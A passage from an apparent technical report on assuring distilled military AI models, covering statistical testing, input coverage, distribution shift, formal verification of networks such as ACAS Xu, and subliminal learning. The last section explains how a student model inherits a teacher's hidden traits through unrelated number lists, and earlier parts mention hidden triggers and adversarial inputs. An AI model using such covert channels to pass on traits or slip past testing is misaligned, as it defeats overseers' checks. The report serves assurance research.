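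Testers could try to use the teacher's test results in place of some of the student's, because the student's error rate is at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. To show that this total is below 1 in 1,000, they could show that each part is below 1 in 2,000. That takes 5,990 tests of the teacher without an error and 5,990 messages without a disagreement, and confidence in the combined result falls to 90%. A student is very unlikely to pass, because the agreement that Ramesh and colleagues measured was far lower than this requires.

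### Dividing the tests for evacuation requests

The authority has to decide what counts as a failure. Testers should count a message as failed if any line is wrong, and record which lines caused the failure. They can't work out the error rate for whole messages from the rates for single lines, because it also depends on whether errors cluster in the same messages. Suppose the device fills in all nine lines of the form and each line is right 99.9% of the time. If errors on different lines are independent, about 0.9% of messages (1 − 0.999<sup>9</sup>) will contain at least one error. If errors cluster in the same difficult messages, the share is lower, and could be as low as 0.1%.

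They also need an operational profile, which is a record of how often each kind of input occurs in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operating domain for automated cars is essentially such a profile without the frequencies. Leaving out the frequencies can distort the results badly. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the figure there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have got this result by weighting the error rates for cats and dogs by how common each animal is.

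Suppose soldiers dictate their requests to the evacuation student, so the tests also cover the speech recogniser. The shares below are invented, but a force would estimate real ones from exercises and past operations. The last column shows the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, if the student makes no mistakes in that group.

| Kind of message | Share of use | Tests out of 3,000 | Failure rate could still be |
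|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| Background noise | 20% | 600 | 0.5% |
| Unfamiliar accent | 10% | 300 | 1.0% |
| Unusual abbreviations | 8% | 240 | 1.2% |
| Incomplete | 7% | 210 | 1.4% |
| Two or more of these problems | 5% | 150 | 2.0% |

Three thousand clean tests show that the overall rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they give much less evidence about the rare groups. If medics want to show that each group's rate is below 1 in 100, the last three groups need 299 tests each, which adds 297 tests in total. Making six separate claims also raises the risk that a bad group passes by luck. Using 477 tests per group instead of 299 keeps the overall risk at 5%.

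The extra tests make difficult messages more common in the test set than in use, so testers estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying each group's rate by its share of use and adding up the results. Those shares can change. If an enemy starts jamming radios, for instance, noisy messages might rise from 20% to 50% of the total. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a process for keeping such groupings up to date, in which testers find the groups most sensitive to changes in how people use the software and test them more.

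Rare codes need the same treatment. If 1% of messages ask for a ventilator, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the student gets all 30 right, it could miss almost one in ten such requests in use. Wiesbrock suggests dividing inputs into smaller groups until failures are about equally likely throughout each group. He concedes that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough profile is much better than none.

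### Checking combinations of conditions

A student might work with either engine noise or an unfamiliar accent but fail when both are present. Testers can rarely try every combination of conditions, so some use combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of any two conditions, or any three, in as few tests as possible.

Messages to the evacuation student might vary in noise (three levels), accent (three groups), abbreviations (used or not), completeness (complete or incomplete) and urgency (five levels). These conditions form 180 full combinations but only 87 pairs, such as "heavy noise and incomplete". Each test covers ten pairs, and a well-chosen set of 15 tests covers all 87. These tests are not drawn at random, however, and even 15 random tests with no failures would leave a failure rate of up to 18% plausible.

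Supporters and critics of measuring input coverage disagree about its purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops such measures in *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, and staff from the Pentagon's operational test office attended the project's first workshop. Engineers usually judge a set of tests by how much of a program's code it runs, but this measure means little for a neural network. NIST therefore argues that measuring input coverage may be the only way to tell whether tests of autonomous systems are adequate. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial test sets give no valid failure rate, because they don't reflect how often each combination of inputs occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues agree that full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown.

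Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer either. Many faults recorded in large computer systems would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, and Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at over 60%.

Developers can use combinatorial tests to find gaps while they can still add training data, and the authority can use random tests to see how often the finished student fails. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) combines both ideas in one data set, following guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency. It first checks that the data reflect the operating domain in the right proportions, then that no important combination is missing. The order matters because adding data to correct the proportions also changes which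 combinations are present. Using a separate data set for each kind of test avoids this problem but requires more labels.

### A detector that moved north

Coverage measures can also warn that a model is about to operate outside the conditions it was trained in. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a small network to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 satellite images of Southern California. It was 93% accurate on about 10,000 images of Northern California, below the 98% they wanted.

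The researchers described each image by 12 measures of colour and brightness, divided each measure into three levels, and noted whether the image showed an aircraft. This gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs of a level and a class (aircraft or no aircraft). The southern images contained 60 of these pairs (83%) and the northern ones 67 (93%). They then calculated what share of the pairs in the new region was missing from the old one. Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12%) didn't occur in the south, and all eight involved aircraft. Only one of the 60 southern pairs was missing from the north.

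The smaller northern set was therefore more varied. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues explain in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that a model trained on it lost no accuracy in the south, and that the coverage measure could have been used to predict this, even though the number of images suggested the opposite.

Cody and colleagues then moved 157 northern images with missing combinations into the training set, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%. Adding 157 random northern images raised it to only 95%. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the selected images were probably among the hardest and moving them also removed them from the test. If the original network had misclassified all 157, removing them would have raised its accuracy from 93% to about 94.4% without any retraining.

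Coverage is only useful if it includes the conditions that affect the model's results. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, left particular conditions out of the training data for another aircraft detector. The type of terrain and the hour of day significantly affected the results, but the camera angle did not. They also describe a sponsor that has a model trained in the desert and a coming mission in the Arctic. If the model's training data cover the new conditions, the sponsor can use it. If another model's data cover them better, the sponsor should use that model instead. If neither model's data cover them, the sponsor should collect more data or have a person supervise the model in the conditions that are missing.

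### When the test results stop applying

Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An image classifier's accuracy can drop very sharply when the kind of image changes. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on 500 real photographs in each of 100 classes scored 77.1% on ordinary test images and 66.1% on new photographs that other researchers had collected in much the same way. It scored 30.8% on art and other renditions of the same objects, 21.1% on sketches, and 4.3% on photographs selected because they fool classifiers.

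The 11-point drop on new photographs is more worrying for a force than the result on sketches. Few drones will have to recognise sketches of ships, whereas the researchers who collected the new photographs were trying to reproduce the original conditions. For the evacuation student, messages from exercises are the nearest equivalent to the original test set. Real casualties, a new ally's vocabulary or a new edition of the form could each make the inputs differ from those messages at least as much as the new photographs differed from the originals.

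The calculation does not hold if an enemy chooses the inputs. A random sample shows how often the student fails on typical images, but an enemy looks for the images on which it fails. If one paint pattern makes a warship look like a cargo ship to the student, the enemy can paint every warship that way. The student could then fail every time, even though it failed only once in 10,000 tests. Testers need people who try to fool the model, and these people produce a list of weaknesses rather than a failure rate. Random tests can also miss a hidden trait that appears only in response to a rare phrase, and finding such traits takes separate methods.

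### Whether large models cope better with unfamiliar inputs

A large teacher may fail less often than its small student when conditions change, but the argument so far treats them as equals. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) measured how size affects student image models distilled from a teacher with 46 million weights. The students were trained to withstand images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors.

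| Student's weights | Ordinary images | Images altered by the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.9% | 44.3% |
| 5 million | 81.9% | 48.8% |
| 11 million | 83.6% | 51.8% |

The smallest student was 4.8 points behind the largest on ordinary images and 7.5 points behind under attack. Testing on ordinary images alone would have understated how much performance fell when the student was made smaller. Pruning had a similar effect in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

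Developers have to measure robustness on the student itself, because a robust teacher doesn't ensure a robust student. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that distillation can pass on a teacher's robustness if developers set it up properly, for instance by including altered inputs in the training data. But *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that even the most robust image teachers could produce students with poor robustness. It classed some robust teachers as "ineffective" because their students did worse, on average, than networks trained to resist attacks without a teacher.

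This evidence concerns size more than generality, since all these image models were built for a single task. A general language model is trained on far more slang, abbreviations and broken English than any set of evacuation messages contains, so it may well handle a soldier's unusual wording better. *WARBENCH* also suggests this, though its small models were not trained for the task. But a general model's breadth also creates weaknesses, such as following written commands hidden in an image.

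An authority can settle this question for a particular function by testing both models on the same messages from outside the expected conditions. If the teacher fails on one in 10,000 of these messages and the student on one in 2,000, each needs 2,995 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But the teacher would have a 74% chance of passing them all, compared with 22% for the student.

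## Proving properties of small networks

A network's size matters more for formal verification than for testing, because a proof has to account for every unit in the network.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier searches the set for a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the condition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier establishes that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the set. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

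### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network decides how hard a drone should steer back to its planned path. Its input, *x*, is the drone's distance from the path in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. It has two hidden units of the most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output, *y*, is their sum:

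*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*),  *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

The developers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2.5 while the drone is between 1 metre left and 2 metres right of the path. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each unit in turn. If *x* lies between −1 and 2, then *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 2, *h*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1, and *y* between 0 and 3.

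An upper bound of 3 neither proves nor disproves the condition. The output could reach 3 only if *h*<sub>1</sub> were 2 while *h*<sub>2</sub> was 1, which would put the drone on both sides of the path at once. Interval bounds miss this because they treat the units as independent. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when their bounds are too loose, although they work well in practice.

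Splitting the input range at 0 and bounding each part separately solves this problem. For *x* from −1 to 0, *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *y* is at most 1. For *x* from 0 to 2, *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *y* is at most 2. Both bounds are below 2.5, which completes the proof. If the limit were 1.5, the second bound would be too high to prove the property, and testing *x* = 2 would give a counterexample.

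Each split fixes whether one unit passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, and computers can solve it easily. But *n* units have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units, and doubling the number of units squares the number of combinations. Verifiers are practical only because good bounds let them rule out most combinations without examining each one.

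### ACAS Xu: a table compressed into networks

The closest precedent for proving properties of a distilled student is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the aircraft's position and speed with those of an intruder and gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified avionics, so in 2016 Kyle Julian and his collaborators proposed training a neural network to reproduce the table. The teacher was therefore a table rather than a general model.

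A later version used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. In simulations described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), compressed versions performed as well as the table.

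Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a verifier for these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. During the search, it lets ReLU units temporarily have impossible values, then repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, it often had bounds tight enough to settle the rest.

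The third property in the table, one of the ten they checked, shows how exact a condition has to be. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed must be at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

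| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 without a result | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 hours |
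| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
| Four rules about particular situations, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder from the left | 1 each | 4 proofs | 5 to 50 hours each |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No result | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

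The 35 counterexamples were harmless. They arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the condition was wrong rather than the networks. The remaining counterexample was a real error, because the network's advisory differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network.

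They could tell these cases apart because the table provided a reference answer for every situation it listed. The table also let developers find the regions where a network reproduced it poorly and adjust the training. A general language model is a much weaker reference. It will answer any message, but its answer may be wrong, so a disagreement with the small model doesn't show which of the two made the mistake.

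Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory, so they don't show that aircraft following the advisories will avoid each other. Proving that would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### What the proofs left out

The ten properties cover only parts of the networks' behaviour, so a network can satisfy all of them and still often differ from the lookup table it was trained to imitate. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched them in 92 to 99% of the situations where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it is a turn. The comparison may overstate the problem, because the researchers don't state whether they tested each network only on the vertical separation it was trained for. Some disagreements may also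 be mild, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the properties on the tables themselves and found that some fail. For instance, the tables sometimes give a strong turn despite a large vertical separation if the previous advisory was "weak left" or "weak right". This doesn't contradict the earlier work, since Katz and colleagues had tried to prove that rule only for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". But a student network that copied the tables perfectly would break a version of the rule that also covered "weak left" and "weak right".

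They then compressed the tables without a network. A decision diagram stores a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and keeps one copy of each repeated branch. This reduced each of the system's five tables from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing any advisory. A program generated from the diagrams gave the right answer for every entry, about 90 million per table. The diagrams store the best advisory but not the scores, so they can't handle several intruders at once. But if a function has a complete table, developers should try exact compression before distillation.

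### Distilling into a decision tree

Developers can also choose a type of student that is easier to check. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the intruder is closer than 2,000 feet, and gives an answer at the end of each path. If each test compares one input with a cutoff, every path covers a box of inputs that all get the same answer. To prove that the tree never gives "clear of conflict" at close range, a program only needs to check the boxes that include close range. A tree with 1,000 paths has 1,000 boxes, compared with up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations for an ACAS Xu network.

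*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced a method called VIPER for distilling a network into such a tree. The teacher is a network that has learned by trial and error to choose actions, for example in a simulator. It also estimates the total future reward that each action would bring. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the situations it gets into. (The first round uses the teacher instead.)
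2. Label each situation with the action the teacher would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample in which the situations that matter most appear most often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

At the end, the developers keep the tree that performed best. As in on-policy distillation, the student learns from situations that its own mistakes lead to. The weight of a situation *s* in step 3 is

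*V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the teacher expects if it acts as usual, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it expects if it takes action *a* first. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. If a wrong turn costs 1 point in open sky and 100 points near an intruder, the second situation counts 100 times as much.

An older method, DAGGER, uses only the teacher's chosen actions. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but still larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that VIPER works only with a fixed list of actions, and that nobody can follow a very deep tree by hand, though a program can still check it.

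Decision trees work well when their inputs are meaningful numbers, such as distances and speeds. They suit raw images less well, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about a ship. Recent work on games therefore first uses another neural network to find the objects in an image. If a ship recogniser were built this way, developers could check its tree completely, but not the network it depends on to detect objects.

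### How large a network can be

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. *Reluplex* averaged 2.7 hours per proof of the first property, though on different hardware.

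The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds that keep track of how the units depend on each other. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generator of road images, with a network that checks them | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Indoor object classifier | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
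| Photograph classifier, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the people who proposed these problems chose their difficulty and often removed the easy ones. But the rows still show that no single size limit applies. Tools can handle tens of millions of weights if only a few inputs vary, and may fail on a few million if thousands do. How far the inputs can vary also matters. When Katz and colleagues allowed the inputs of an ACAS Xu network to vary by up to 0.01 around one point, the proof took 6 seconds, compared with four hours at 0.1.

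Size still affects how much can be proved about otherwise similar networks. The competition organisers describe two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, both trained in a way that makes proofs easier. The tool had to prove that changing every colour value by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 could not alter the answer. The smaller network classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and the tool could prove 66.0% both correct and stable. The wider network classified 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove only 60.3% both correct and stable, and it ran out of time on 14.3% of images, compared with 6.6% for the smaller network. With changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the smaller design classified only 57.2% of images correctly, and the tool could prove 35.5% both correct and stable.

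Language models use transformers, which are harder to verify. The two image transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 weights and two or three layers, because their developers shrank them to make proofs feasible. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A small language model with 350 million weights, such as the PLA's code summariser, is over 4,000 times as large. Ladner and colleagues describe no competition network that writes text.

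Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such failure and the tool in fourth place had 94. Running the network easily exposes a wrong counterexample, but a wrong proof is harder to detect. *Reluplex* used rounded arithmetic, which could in principle make a proof invalid. A certifier should therefore ask for results from at least two independent tools. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

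### Why images and language are harder

The ACAS Xu properties are useful because engineers can define "an intruder straight ahead" with five ranges of numbers and know which advisory would be wrong in that situation, but nobody can define "every image of a warship" that way.

Researchers therefore start from an image with a known label and prove that small changes don't alter the answer. The changes can be tiny, and for the indoor object classifier, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof offers some protection against an attacker who alters pixels slightly, but not against fog, fresh paint or a different viewing angle. It also covers only the images the researchers started from. The 66.0% in the photograph experiment is a test result, and it predicts performance on new images only if they resemble the 10,000 in the sample.

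The condition for an image detector is harder to write, because the detector reports where objects are as well as what they are. One competition problem uses a much smaller version of YOLO, a common detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. It requires that at least one of the detector's boxes still identify the original object after a small change to the image. A detector could meet this condition and also report a ship that isn't there.

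Some researchers use a second network to describe realistic changes to an input. In one set of problems, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks whether a classifier labels them all correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. These proofs cover larger and more natural changes, but only those the generator can produce.

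For language, the competition includes a sentence classifier called safeNLP. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights sorts them into two classes. One version recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. The researchers generated variants of each sentence, with misspellings, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing all their numbers. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the right class. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

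A point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so the 662 counterexamples aren't necessarily sentences that the classifier misread. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new phrasing could fall outside the box.

### What developers can prove about the evacuation student

The evacuation student could have the same structure, with a pretrained language model that turns the message into numbers and a small final network that produces the 28 scores. Developers could then verify the final network as in safeNLP, but the language model would be too large for current tools. The strongest guarantees come from the output layer and from the ordinary software around the student.

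| Property | How to establish it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Every output is a valid code or "not stated" | Fixed output layer | All messages |
| No request goes out with a line "not stated" | Check in ordinary software | All messages |
| If the message contains "hoist", line 4 can't be "none" unless the sender confirms it | Rule in ordinary software | All messages with that exact word |
| Listed misspellings don't change the codes | Run every variant | The listed variants of known messages |
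| Small changes in the numbers don't change the codes | Verifier | The final network, near known messages |
| The codes match what the soldier meant | Tests against medics' codes | A statistical estimate only |
| The student recognises every message outside its domain | Tests | A statistical estimate only |

The rule about "hoist" is crude. It triggers a confirmation request when a soldier writes "no hoist needed", and it misses "winch". But it works no matter how badly the student misreads the message, and an engineer can check it in minutes. Medics could write similar rules for the other dangerous mistakes, such as reporting "no enemy" when the message mentions gunfire.

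Running the student on every variant amounts to a proof if the list is finite. If a message has ten words and each has three possible spellings, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 variants. At a tenth of a second each, running them all takes under 100 minutes. Medics have to code the message only once, as long as none of the spellings changes its meaning. A 100-word message has far too many variants for this, so developers would have to limit how many words can change at once.

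Most of these guarantees don't depend on distillation, since a teacher with restricted outputs can be given the same checks and rules. The student's smaller size makes running variants faster. A teacher that took ten seconds per message would need almost a week to run the same list. The smaller size would help with formal verification only if the whole student were small enough for the tools to handle. That is realistic for functions with a few numerical inputs, but not for one that has to understand soldiers' messages.

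Every proof also needs a condition that someone has written down. Developers can rule out a wrong code for a listed misspelling, but they can't write a condition for a tendency they don't know the student has inherited.

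## How traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model inherits a trait from its teacher through data that don't show the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues named the effect in a July 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Several groups have since repeated the experiment and agree that the effect is real, but they disagree about what causes it.

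### Number lists from a teacher that favours cats

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two copies of one language model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets a hidden instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers then ask it to continue short lists of random numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, the researchers ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

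A person can't see anything unusual in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes some examples from a teacher model instructed to love owls. Given the list 948, 434, 908, 128, 142, 275, 130, the teacher repeated the seven numbers and added 325, 418 and 512.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, named the cat as its favourite animal in 2% of answers before training on the teacher's numbers and in 68% afterwards, averaged over six runs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), each student was compared with a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and the control students did not acquire the preference.

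Some students acquired a persona or a writing style. When Blank and colleagues told the teacher that it was a pirate, a student trained on the teacher's numbers introduced itself as Captain Jack of the Black Pearl. A student whose teacher favoured haiku described a river in three short lines of verse. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, connected students trained on numbers to an image generator, which then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often.

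Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight more tasks. The effect is uneven, however, and when the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales passed to the student in nearly 100% of cases while a preference for giraffes never did.

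### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a mathematical argument. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights change a little when it acquires the trait. Those weights produce all of the teacher's outputs, so its answers also change slightly on inputs unrelated to the trait. If the student trains to match those answers, its weights tend to change in the same direction as the teacher's did.

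A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Its output for an input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) is *a* · *x*<sub>1</sub> + *b* · *x*<sub>2</sub>, and both weights start at 0. The trait is an output of 1 for the input (3, 1). A training step changes each weight by the product of the error, that weight's input, and a step size of 0.1. One step on the trait changes the teacher's weights to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, which gives an output of exactly 1.

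The student trains on an unrelated input, (1, −2), and never on (3, 1). For (1, −2), the teacher's output is now 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the student's is 0. One step changes the student's *a* to 0.01 and its *b* to −0.02. Although *b* has moved away from the teacher's value, the student's output for (3, 1) has risen from 0 to 0.01. If the student trains only on (1, −2), the rise stops at 0.02, because the two models' outputs for that input then match. If it also trains on (1, 1), only the teacher's exact weights match both outputs, so the student acquires the whole trait.

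For larger models, the same calculation gives

Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = *η* · |*J* Δ<sub>T</sub>|² ≥ 0

where Δ<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's change in weights, Δ<sub>S</sub> is the student's first step, *η* is the step size, and *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore moves it in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it.

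The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, because in a real network the effect of one weight depends on all the others. A student that started from different random weights would have a different *J*, so closing the same gap would change its weights in a different direction.

An experiment with handwritten digits, also from the original paper, tests the argument without any language. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three that stood for nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the teacher's other three outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average,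 compared with 10% for guessing. None of the outputs it copied referred to a digit, whereas the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment learned about threes from the probabilities for "3".

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only the start of training, while the two models are still close. Kitkana and Arora measured what happens later. On a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), the similarity between the student's steps and steps that would improve digit recognition averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the component that improved digit recognition from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. A very small component can therefore cause the whole effect if it persists for long enough.

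*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also predicts, and confirms by experiment, that transfer increases with the number of meaningless outputs and that random noise produces more transfer than real images. More varied comparisons determine more of the teacher's weights, much as the second input did in the two-weight model.

The argument explains why unrelated data can pass on a trait, but not why a preference for whales passes to the student and one for giraffes doesn't, or which numbers in the lists matter. It also doesn't predict the usually weaker transfer that Tang and colleagues found between models with different starting weights.

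### Coupled tokens

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the signal lies in accidental links between tokens. A language model computes a score for each of its many thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't raise one token's score without also raising some others. In their account, "owl" is linked to "087", so an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

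*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) supports this with an intervention. Each trait was a single token, such as "seven", and the student acquired it even though the researchers left that token out of its training. When they changed the model so that the token no longer overlapped with its coupled neighbours, the transfer fell almost to zero. A similar change in random directions had no effect.

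Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that coupling can't be the whole explanation. They removed the coupled tokens from the training data, and the students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues add that a student that favours cats never names the cat when asked for its *least* favourite animal. If training had merely raised the score of the word "cat", the student should have given "cat" more often for that question too.

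Hadley and Gultepe tested the broader idea that the links are accidental. If a link were meaningful, such as a teacher that favours cats writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, random changes to the model's weights should weaken it. When they added noise to the weights before making the two copies, transfer instead became stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in the other. This is good evidence against meaningful links, though they tried only one way of adding noise.

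The importance of particular numbers also seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Training on these lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, even though the lists didn't retain the teacher's ordering. In OLMo models, it preserved only 5 to 36%. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. Coupling between single tokens fits the Pythia results well, but in the other models much of the signal depends on which numbers come before.

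### Positions where teachers diverge

Schrodi and colleagues looked for the positions in the lists that carry the signal. At most positions, a teacher that favours owls and one that favours lions would write the same next token, so that token gives the student no information about the animal. At a few positions, the two teachers would write different tokens. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded these "divergence tokens" from the student's training.

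This accounts for the shuffling results, since a number that is revealing after one sequence may be ordinary after another. It also explains how a student can learn a trait from data almost identical to an unbiased teacher's. It doesn't explain how a handful of unusual digits produces a preference for owls, or why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't.

### A direction inside the model

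Blank and colleagues' account concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token between input and output. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking like a pirate. It has one number for each activation at a layer, so adding it moves those activations in a specific direction.

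The researchers obtained one vector from the teacher and one from the student:

*v*<sub>teacher</sub> = average of [*h*(trait instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)]

*v*<sub>student</sub> = average of [*h*<sub>student</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>original</sub>(*x*)]

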